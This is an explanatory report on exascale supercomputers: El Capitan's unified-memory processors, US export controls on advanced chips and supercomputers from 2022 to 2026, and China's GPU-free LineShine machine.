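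El Capitan's main novelty is its processor, AMD's MI300A, which combines 24 CPU cores and six GPU chips in one package. The cores and GPU chips share 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Each node has four MI300As, and the machine has 11,136 nodes, or 44,544 processors in total.

On a node with separate memories, a program creates one array in the CPU's memory and another in the GPU's. It copies the data across, runs the calculation on the GPU and copies the answer back. On Frontier, moving an array to a GPU chip takes about 45 times as long as reading it from the chip's own memory. On an MI300A, the CPU cores fill a single array and the GPU works on it in place, which saves the copying time and the memory for the duplicate. Packaging the CPU, GPU and memory together also saves power, because data travels a shorter distance.

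*Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of unified physical memory by rewriting six small scientific programs to use one shared copy of their data. The new versions ran at least as fast as the originals and needed up to 44% less memory. Earlier systems used software to make separate memories look like one, which often made programs run two to three times slower.

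The design also has drawbacks. Programs written for separate memories still run on El Capitan, but they make unnecessary copies of data until someone changes them. El Capitan also lacks a larger, slower memory for data that doesn't fit in the fast memory. It has 5.4 petabytes of memory in total, while Frontier had 9.2 petabytes with its original 9,408 nodes, although some of Frontier's memory holds duplicate data.

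### Results and the original power target

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Livermore |
| Builders | HPE, AMD | Intel, HPE | HPE, AMD |
| Contract value | over $600 million | over $500 million | $600 million |
| Nodes | 9,408, later 9,856 | 10,624 | 11,136 |
| Processors per node | 1 CPU, 4 GPUs | 2 CPUs, 6 GPUs | 4 combined CPU-GPU packages |
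| Interconnect | Slingshot-11 | Slingshot-11 | Slingshot-11 |
| First listed HPL score | 1.102 exaflops (June 2022) | 0.585 exaflops (November 2023) | 1.742 exaflops (November 2024) |
| Latest HPL score | 1.353 exaflops | 1.012 exaflops | 1.809 exaflops |
| Power | 24.6 MW | 38.7 MW | 29.7 MW |
| Power per exaflop on HPL | 18.2 MW | 38.2 MW | 16.4 MW |
| Operations per second per watt | 55 billion | 26 billion | 61 billion |

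The target of 20 megawatts per exaflop, or 50 billion operations per second per watt, goes back to a 2008 study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The *Frontier* paper explains the reasoning. A supercomputer then cost about $100 million and ran for about five years, and a megawatt of power cost about $1 million a year. At 20 megawatts, a laboratory would spend as much on electricity over those five years as on the machine. The study's designs would have needed 68 to 155 megawatts per exaflop.

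Frontier met the target when it debuted, performing 52 billion operations per second per watt, and El Capitan exceeds the target by about a fifth. Aurora achieves little more than half the target efficiency and also exceeds ECP's upper limit of 30 megawatts per machine. But the financial argument for the target has weakened, because exascale machines cost five or six times as much as the study assumed. By the same rule, a $600 million machine could use 120 megawatts.

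Germany's JUPITER Booster is slightly more efficient than El Capitan. In November 2025 it reached 1.000 exaflop on 15.8 megawatts, or 63 billion operations per second per watt. It uses Nvidia processors that pair a CPU with a GPU. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) describes it as the first exascale system outside the United States, which is true of systems on the list. Germany had a listed exascale machine seven months before China did, so the contest was not only between two countries, although JUPITER's processors are an American design.

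### Nuclear weapons work

El Capitan ran unclassified programs until March 2025, when LLNL moved it to a classified network. It began regular weapons work that September. LLNL (2026) reports that the machine can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems a day at standard resolution, or 170 at high resolution. Designers need many runs because they don't know every property of an ageing warhead exactly. They vary the uncertain properties from run to run and use the spread of the results to judge how reliable the prediction is. Rob Neely, who heads weapon simulation at the laboratory, told reporters that the machine would let his staff include manufacturing imperfections and hostile environments in their simulations, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025).

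The machine also supports new weapons. LLNL is designing the W87-1, which it calls the first modern warhead made entirely from newly manufactured parts. The United States does not plan to test it with a nuclear explosion, so the laboratory will certify it from simulations, non-nuclear experiments and data from earlier tests.

Outsiders cannot check the accuracy of the classified results, but an unclassified test gives some idea of the gain in speed. In 2018 a team used 4,096 nodes of Sierra, Livermore's previous large machine, to simulate how two fluids mix when a heavy one pushes into a lighter one. A similar instability occurs when a fusion capsule implodes. The simulation divided space into 97.5 billion zones, the most that Sierra could hold. Hill reports that El Capitan ran it about twice as fast on half as many nodes, so each node worked about four times as fast.

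At that rate, all of El Capitan would do about 11 times as much as those 4,096 Sierra nodes. This is within the gain of 8 to 16 times that NNSA, the agency that oversees Livermore, had forecast for detailed weapon simulations. The gain per node follows memory speed more closely than arithmetic speed. An MI300A is 7.1 times as fast as one of Sierra's GPUs on Linpack, but its memory is only 4.2 times as fast.

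### Open science

Frontier and Aurora serve civilian scientists, who compete for time on them. In its first year Aurora hosted 34 projects from the department's largest allocation programme, on subjects including black holes, fusion reactors and blood flow. El Capitan has a smaller unclassified counterpart, Tuolumne, whose peak of 288 petaflops is more than twice Sierra's.

One of El Capitan's unclassified projects, a tsunami warning model for the Cascadia fault off the Pacific coast of North America, won the Gordon Bell Prize in November 2025. The team ran the most demanding calculations on El Capitan in advance so that, in an earthquake, a much smaller computer could use pressure sensor data to calculate in less than 0.2 seconds how the sea floor had moved. An exascale machine is useful for this advance work because a day's delay or a hardware failure would do no harm.

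### What the software effort produced

ECP was ending when Aurora became available, so only a few teams could use it to test whether their programs had met the project's target of a fiftyfold speedup. Allen and colleagues report speedups of 89 times for a simulation of atoms in materials, 84 times for a nuclear reactor and 277 times for cosmology. Aurora's theoretical peak is only about 100 times that of the 20-petaflop machines used for comparison, so much of the cosmology speedup must come from better algorithms and programming. The three teams that took measurements may also have been the best prepared.

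A separate set of test programs had the same fiftyfold goal, with more mixed results. Three of the four simulation programs met the goal, improving 54- to 60-fold. The fourth, Nekbone, which solves equations for fluid flow, improved only 22-fold because its speed depends on the GPUs' memory.

The project's more lasting product may be software that works on different manufacturers' processors. Nvidia, AMD and Intel each promote a different language for programming GPUs, and few research groups can maintain three versions of a large program. Department of Energy laboratories developed two libraries, Kokkos and RAJA, that let scientists write each calculation once and run it using the right language for each machine. The first Aurora projects used these libraries widely, along with OpenMP, an industry standard with a similar purpose.

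Livermore had converted its main simulation programs to RAJA for Sierra, which has Nvidia GPUs. According to figures from Hill that Livermore published, preparing four of these programs for Sierra took 12 to 41 times as much staff time as later moving them to El Capitan's AMD processors. RAJA explains only part of the difference, because Sierra was the laboratory's first large GPU machine and its programmers had to reorganise their programs for GPUs in any case. But they did not have to repeat that work when they switched from Nvidia to AMD.

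## American controls on chips for supercomputers and AI, 2022 to 2026

Before October 2022, the US Commerce Department tried to keep American technology out of Chinese supercomputers by putting named organisations on its Entity List. That month, five months after Frontier passed an exaflop, it issued a rule that applies to any machine in China above a certain speed, whoever owns it, and to any chip above a certain speed exported there. China's supercomputing and AI efforts needed the same kinds of chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" and intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

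Controls that listed buyers by name had been easy to evade, as NUDT showed by buying under an alias. The bureau also argued that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users made it hard for a seller to know where a product would end up. With a technical threshold, sellers depend less on guessing who will use the product.

American officials began with private notices in late August 2022, telling Nvidia and AMD to limit exports of their fastest data-centre GPUs, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The general rule followed about six weeks later.

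### The legal definition of a supercomputer

Under the rule, a supercomputer is a system with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops in FP64, or 200 petaflops in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. TaihuLight passed the FP64 threshold in 2016. Because the definition uses the theoretical peak, officials can apply it without a benchmark result, and keeping a machine off the TOP500 does not exempt it.

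The volume, about 1,180 cubic metres, equals that of a room of 6,400 square feet filled to a height of 6.5 feet, the height of the racks. At 16 square feet per rack, the room would hold 400 racks with no space between them. Without a volume limit, a company's server rooms in different cities might together legally count as one supercomputer.

Anyone supplying certain chips, computers or components needs a licence if they know the goods will go into such a machine in China. Under American export law, knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable. The requirement also covers goods for designing, installing, maintaining or repairing the machine. BIS allows no exceptions, even for replacement parts that a supplier could otherwise ship freely. Officials will normally refuse a licence unless the user is a company based in the United States or in certain friendly countries.

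The bureau expected the supercomputer requirement to produce five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 under the new chip controls. Few suppliers would apply for a licence they were almost certain to be refused, but officials also seem to have expected the chip thresholds to affect far more trade.

### How many GPUs make a supercomputer

Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has a published peak of 67 trillion operations per second in both FP64 and FP32. The number needed for each threshold is therefore:

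- 100,000 trillion ÷ 67 trillion ≈ 1,493 GPUs in FP64
- 200,000 trillion ÷ 67 trillion ≈ 2,986 GPUs in FP32

Reaching either threshold is enough, so 1,493 GPUs qualify as a supercomputer. They fit in 187 servers of eight GPUs each, or 47 racks of four servers each. The FP64 figure includes the GPU's matrix units. The vector units alone reach 34 trillion operations per second, which would raise the number of GPUs needed to 2,942, but "maximum" presumably means the higher speed.

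The same calculation for other Nvidia GPUs, again from the company's published specifications, gives quite different results:

| GPU | FP64 peak (trillion operations per second) | GPUs for 100 petaflops | FP32 peak (trillion operations per second) | GPUs for 200 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 5,129 | 19.5 | 10,257 |
| H100 | 67 | 1,493 | 67 | 2,986 |
| Blackwell, in GB200 racks | 40 | 2,500 | 80 | 2,500 |
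| H20, made for China | 1 | 100,000 | 44 | 4,546 |

These numbers are modest by the standards of AI companies. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a large language model released in 2024, on about 16,000 H100s, more than ten times the legal minimum. The rule grew out of concern about nuclear weapons simulation, but it would also apply to a Chinese company that wanted a cluster of that size for a chatbot.

To escape the definition by spreading out such a cluster, its owner would have to stay below 1,493 H100s in any space of 400 racks, which means averaging fewer than four GPUs per rack, or less than half a server.

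The definition is still a poor measure of a machine's value for AI, which mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with very little FP64 capability. Their combined peak was 137 petaflops in FP32 and about 2 in FP64, below both thresholds. As newer chips become slower in FP64, a cluster can become better at AI while falling further below the FP64 threshold.

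### Chips made outside the United States

The 2022 rule extends to foreign-made goods because restricting only American products would have had little effect on a Chinese team that designed its own processor and had it made in Taiwan. It covers goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. American licensing rules apply if the supplier knows that the goods will go into a supercomputer in China. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American equipment or software, so the rule reaches most of the world's supply.

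A similar provision applies to 28 organisations already on the Entity List. Sixteen are supercomputing centres, builders and chip designers that the United States had listed in 2015, 2019 and 2021, including Phytium, whose earlier listing did not automatically stop TSMC from making its chips. The other twelve include AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek, another sign that officials had begun to treat supercomputing and AI together. The rule also moved the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial.

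The rule also required a licence to supply factories in China that make processors with a 14- or 16-nanometre process or better, and American citizens and companies needed one to help those factories. SMIC makes OceanLight's processor with a 14-nanometre process, which is just advanced enough to be covered. SMIC could keep the equipment it already had, but the rule made expansion and repairs harder.

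### The chip thresholds and Nvidia's redesigns

The original chip control required a licence only for chips whose links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and whose performance score was at least 4,800. The score was a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which put different precisions on one scale. An A100 scores 4,992 both at 8 bits, where it performs 624 trillion operations per second, and at 16 bits, where it performs 312 trillion.

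Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the low-precision speed of the A100 and H100 but slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. This allowed Nvidia to sell them to China without a licence. Slower links make it harder to train a large model across many chips, but they do not prevent it, as DeepSeek's use of the H800 showed.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about links and kept 4,800 as the main threshold for the speed score, which it named total processing performance (TPP). It also set lower thresholds for chips with a high score per square millimetre of silicon, so that a manufacturer couldn't split a restricted chip into several smaller ones and sell them as a set.

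| Chip | TPP | Speed of links (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no | no |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the new limits. The lowest tier of control began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for a chip that scored at least 3.2 per square millimetre. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and scores about 2.9 per square millimetre. The 2023 rule limited arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth, and the H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's 3.35. Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip then spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory.

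### Memory and manufacturing equipment

The bureau announced two rules on 2 December 2024, with memory among their targets. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the first created two more rules for foreign-made goods and changed the controls on supercomputers and manufacturing equipment. The second added 140 entities connected with advanced chip production to the Entity List.

The new memory control covers stacks of HBM that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that every type then in production exceeded. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Without HBM, an accelerator can't supply data to even a good processor fast enough to use it fully. The control does not cover memory already in the same package as a processor, so it did not stop sales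 of the H20. It also had little effect on a machine like OceanLight, whose processor uses only ordinary memory.

Chinese companies had time to prepare for these rules. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM ahead of the expected restrictions. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that Huawei had also obtained more than two million pieces of silicon for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC, through intermediaries that hid who the customer was. The latest Ascend chip at the time used two pieces, so Huawei had enough for up to a million chips, before losses in assembly.

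In January 2025 the bureau moved to close that route. Chip factories must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the American government trusts its designer or the factory can show otherwise.

China's own output was much smaller than Huawei's stockpile. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its main Ascend model in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, or about 100,000 more than Kessler's maximum. Part of the difference may come from counting chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC's silicon. That silicon could have supplied several years of production at the rate Kessler gave, so figures for finished Ascend chips overstate what Chinese factories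 could make on their own.

### New listings and changing licences

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

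The new administration continued to list organisations by name. In March 2025 it added several subsidiaries of Inspur, China's largest server manufacturer, for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. It also added Nettrix, Suma Technology and Suma-USI Electronics, which it accused of helping to develop Chinese exascale machines. All three had ties to Sugon, which had been listed in 2019.

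The Trump administration changed its policy on Nvidia's chips several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence for export to China, although the chip was below the published thresholds. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20.

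A rule in January 2026 put this into practice. The bureau would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are above them. The TPP limit for considering a sale was now more than four times the main threshold of 2023. A system with 1,493 H200s would have 100 petaflops in FP64, so the change mattered for scientific computing as well as AI.

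Little of this trade was left by the end of 2026. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in China in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### Smuggling

A licence requirement also does not stop chips from reaching China illegally. Before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the chairman, Tim Scott, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang insisted that Nvidia had followed the export rules and blamed a supply chain in which servers pass through several buyers before anyone installs them.

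Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia tried to inspect the shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, so an inspector can't rely on counting the ones that are running. Nvidia's general counsel eventually put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and the Justice Department is investigating.

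Huang gave no quantities. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. The range is wide because they had to rely on court cases, news reports and online advertisements. In December 2025 federal prosecutors described a single network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

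Even the lowest estimate, 10,000 chips, would be enough for six supercomputers above the legal threshold if the chips were H100s. The same number would be a small addition for a large AI company, so smuggling on this scale undermines the control on supercomputers more than the control on AI.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. Export controls had traditionally applied to goods, software and technical information that crossed a border or changed hands. A company in Beijing could rent GPUs in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there and receive the finished model without moving the hardware.

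A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, according to the bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026). Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers computing for any company whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, such as a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore.

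The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 Blackwell GPUs in GB200 racks

For H100s, the rental limit is therefore about half the number that meets the 2022 definition of a supercomputer. The rental rule also has no limit on physical volume. Data centres count together, however far apart, if their owners have linked them to share work and data. The rule uses TPP, so it covers the low-precision arithmetic used for AI, which the 2022 definition does not count.

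The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips can need a licence. Centres that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. If they continue without it, they may face export restrictions themselves. The bureau also suggested that some earlier rental arrangements may have broken existing rules, though Morrison Foerster considers this contestable.

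To curb smuggling, the same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned users. It also formally repeals most of the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, eighteen months after officials stopped enforcing it.

### What Congress has decided

The Commerce Department made all these rules and can change them as quickly as it changed the licences for the H20. Many members of Congress want to put limits into law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. The Chinese government condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026,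 *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the servicing restrictions, so companies would need American permission instead of facing a complete ban.

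To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives the options as inspections, company declarations and location signals from the chips. One way to use such signals is to send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

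The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require many cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors.

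On 3 December, shortly before he questioned Huang, Scott endorsed adding the three bills to the defence package, which was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Nvidia had helped to defeat a similar measure in 2025 with the White House's support, but this time the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the bills. By 4 December they had not published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

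## LineShine and China's return to first place, 2026

In April 2026 the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen announced LineShine, a machine without GPUs that it hoped would reach two exaflops. The centre had been on the US Entity List since April 2021, so US officials would normally refuse a licence to supply it. In June LineShine entered the TOP500 in first place with 2.198 exaflops on HPL, about 21% more than El Capitan. It was the first Chinese machine to lead the list since TaihuLight in 2017, and it stayed first in November, when the top ten did not change.

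The Shenzhen centre had expected a machine of this size in 2022, when Sugon was to install a two-exaflop system there, but none appeared on the list. LineShine came from a different team and uses a different processor. Shenzhen Government Online (2026) names the head of the design team as Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University who directs the national centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou. According to Dongarra, work on the hardware began in 2023.

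Outsiders could have noticed the project three months before the announcement. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a January paper on simulating charged particles, describes tests on an "LS pilot system" with two LX2 processors per node. It gives only minimum specifications for the chip, which has more than 256 cores and a clock speed of at least 1.3 GHz.

### The LX2 processor

The finished LX2 has 304 Arm cores on two pieces of silicon, or dies, each with four clusters of 38 cores. Every core contains a vector unit, which applies one operation to eight FP64 numbers at a time, and a matrix unit. The matrix unit multiplies every number in one list of eight by every number in another, then adds the 64 products to a table of running totals. Each step performs 128 operations on only 16 inputs. At one step per clock cycle, the 304 cores reach the processor's peak of 60.3 trillion operations per second.

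Repeating this step multiplies two large matrices, which is most of the work in HPL. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) puts the matrix unit's peak at about four times that of the vector unit. A program that can't use the matrix units can therefore reach only about a quarter of LineShine's peak, or roughly 0.7 exaflops.

Putting the matrix units inside the CPU cores avoids the copying between CPU and GPU memory that slows programs on machines like Frontier. The core that prepares the data also does the matrix arithmetic, using the same memory and caches, so the program only has to issue a different instruction. Programs can also interleave vector and matrix instructions, which Dongarra reports increased the number of instructions completed per clock cycle by up to 59%.

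World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race* quotes Dongarra as saying, "They upped us by developing a system that is not reliant on GPUs." Fugaku had already taken this approach, leading the list in 2020 with only CPUs and HBM. LineShine's main addition is its matrix units, which take some effort to use. In *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that most of their program multiplied a matrix by a single list of numbers, which leaves much of the unit idle, so they had to reorganise the calculation to handle eight neighbouring atoms at a time.

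### What the small HBM costs

Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of HBM, so LineShine has about 1.5 petabytes of HBM in total and 11.5 petabytes of ordinary memory. El Capitan has less memory overall, 5.4 petabytes, but all of it is HBM.

The ordinary memory delivers 120 gigabytes per second to each die, or 240 to each processor, about one seventeenth of the HBM's speed. A program that reads from HBM can keep the cores busy by using each number about 120 times. From ordinary memory, it needs far more:

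- 60.3 trillion operations ÷ 30 billion numbers per second ≈ 2,000 times

HPL reuses its data often enough to run efficiently from ordinary memory. LineShine reached 80% of its peak on HPL even though the matrix filled 11.3 petabytes, most of which must have been in ordinary memory. HPCG performs only about two operations per number, so LineShine could reach at most 2.7 petaflops on it if the data came from ordinary memory. It scored 22 petaflops, so the operators must have kept the problem in HBM. A scientific program with a similar pattern will run at that speed only if its active data fit in HBM, which is about a ninth of the machine's memory.

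For larger problems, programmers can let the hardware use the HBM as an automatic cache or move the data themselves with a copying engine on each die. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. While the cores worked on one set of data in HBM, the engine fetched the next. For large transfers, this was up to 1.4 times as fast as having the cores do the copying. Machines like LineShine do "eliminate costly data transfers" between processors and accelerators, as TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* claims, but on LineShine, programs with a lot of data have to copy it between two kinds of memory instead.

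The HBM is also divided, with 4 gigabytes for each cluster of 38 cores. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) reports that access to each part is fast only from its own cluster. Programmers therefore often treat a node as 16 small computers, each with its own share of the data.

### The LingQi network

LineShine's nodes communicate over a Chinese network called LingQi. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each node has eight ports of 200 gigabits per second, for a total of 200 gigabytes per second in each direction. The network interfaces are inside the processor package and can read both kinds of memory directly. In tests, two nodes exchanged 381 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, 95% of the theoretical maximum.

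The switches form a fat tree with four layers. A message climbs the tree until it reaches a switch that also leads to its destination, then descends, passing through at most seven switches. The eight ports connect to two separate copies of the network, with four parallel routes in each.

According to Dongarra, only one of the four layers uses optical links, which are expensive. The designers also saved on long-distance capacity. The links between the two halves of the machine carry at least 3.5 petabits per second, but if all 11,340 nodes in one half sent data to the other at full speed, they would need about 18 petabits per second. Programs should therefore run best when most of their messages travel a short distance.

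### How many nodes and cores

Feng and colleagues give LineShine 22,680 nodes, each with two processors and therefore 608 cores. This number agrees with the TOP500 entry:

- 22,680 nodes × 608 cores = 13,789,440 cores
- 22,680 nodes × 120.6 trillion operations per second ≈ 2.74 exaflops

Zhou's and Chen's teams both describe the full machine as 20,480 nodes. At 256 nodes per cabinet, that is exactly 80 cabinets, but Dongarra's June report mentions more than 90. The centre was probably still adding cabinets when the scientists ran their programs, although it may instead have set aside 80 for the largest jobs.

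The announcement also suggests that the machine was growing. PC Gamer's *China's upcoming all-CPU supercomputer plans to add an extra 47,000 processors* describes the addition as a second phase, but 47,000 is more likely the planned total, because that many processors alone would fill about 92 cabinets.

Many news stories wrongly gave LineShine 2.45 million cores. It has 40,960 processors with 304 cores each, or about 12.45 million cores, so someone evidently dropped the first digit. TechNode (2026) printed the wrong total beside the processor figures, and TechRadar and Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* repeated the mistake. The 1.54 exaflops in these headlines measures AI training speed and isn't comparable to an HPL score.

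### LineShine and El Capitan compared

| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 22,680 | 11,136 |
| HPL score | 2.198 exaflops | 1.809 exaflops |
| Share of theoretical peak | 80% | 64% |
| HPCG score | 22.00 petaflops | 17.41 petaflops |
| Power | 42.2 MW | 29.7 MW |
| Operations per second per watt | 52.1 billion | 60.9 billion |
| HBM | 1.5 petabytes | 5.4 petabytes |

LineShine's theoretical peak is 3% lower than El Capitan's, but it leads on HPL because it uses a larger share of that peak. Its lack of GPUs can't fully explain this, because JUPITER Booster has GPUs and reaches 82% of its peak. LineShine's lead on HPCG is slightly larger, at 26%. TOP500 ranks it only fourth on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test.

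LineShine draws 42% more power than El Capitan. It is only modestly less efficient, though Jon Peddie Research (2026) argues that it won through scale and electricity rather than efficiency. At El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine's HPL score would have taken 36 megawatts instead of 42. LineShine uses 19.2 megawatts per exaflop, within the American target of 20 set in 2008. Its work per watt is about the same as Frontier's at its debut in 2022, and about 70% higher than the figure reported for OceanLight.

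### Simulating a brain

Feng and colleagues used 18,432 nodes to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, and the 100 trillion connections between them. They used brain scans to set how many neurons each small region contained and how likely it was to connect to others, but the program chose the individual connections at random. The connections' strengths stay fixed, so the model can't learn, and the run is better evidence of what the computer can handle than of how a brain works.

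Communication was the main difficulty. When a neuron fires, the program has to send signals to thousands of others, often on different nodes. The messages averaged 357 bytes, while network links usually need several thousand bytes per packet to approach full speed. The team combined messages going in the same direction. They also made use of the time signals take to travel through a brain. If a signal isn't due until many simulated steps later, the network can deliver it while the cores are still calculating. Together these changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version using standard communication routines.

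Memory was the other difficulty. The program can recreate connections from a random-number seed whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them all. The LX2's matrix units generate the random numbers. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original.

The team ran two tests of how well the program used additional nodes. In the first, they enlarged the model in proportion to the number of nodes, from 144 to 18,432. The main part of the program kept 91% of its efficiency, or 77% with start-up and shutdown included. In the second, they ran the same whole-brain model on 4,608 nodes and then on four times as many, which made it 3.8 times as fast. A half-brain model gained less, running only 5.7 times as fast on eight times as many nodes, because each node had too little calculation left to hide the time spent on communication.

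The program reached 24.4 petaflops, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. This is close to the share of its peak that LineShine reaches on HPCG, as expected for a program that spends much of its time fetching scattered data.

### What the builders have not disclosed

The TOP500 entry describes the LX2 only as a custom Chinese processor. Dongarra could not determine who makes it or which manufacturing process they use. The centre has not published the machine's cost.

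The Tom's Hardware article *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* suggests by elimination that SMIC makes the chip with a 7-nanometre-class process. TSMC and Samsung need an American licence to make such a chip for a listed Chinese centre, and SMIC is the most advanced chip manufacturer in China. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Huawei had obtained large amounts of silicon from TSMC through intermediaries.

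Many reports state as fact that Huawei designed the LX2. The best evidence is the software. The lattice gauge paper used Huawei's BiSheng compiler and its Hyper MPI communication library, and Zhou's team used a mathematical library that Huawei wrote for Kunpeng, its line of Arm server processors. TechNode also calls the network Lingqu, Huawei's Chinese name for its UnifiedBus interconnect.

None of this proves who designed the processor, because other Arm chips can run much of the same software. Phytium, which supplied NUDT's Tianhe machines, also designs Arm processors. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) credits the machine to Lu's team, and TOP500 names the builder as the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center. Huawei very probably supplied some of the technology and is the most likely designer of the LX2, but neither the company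 nor the centre has confirmed its role. Both have a reason to stay silent, because naming the suppliers would show American officials where to direct new restrictions.

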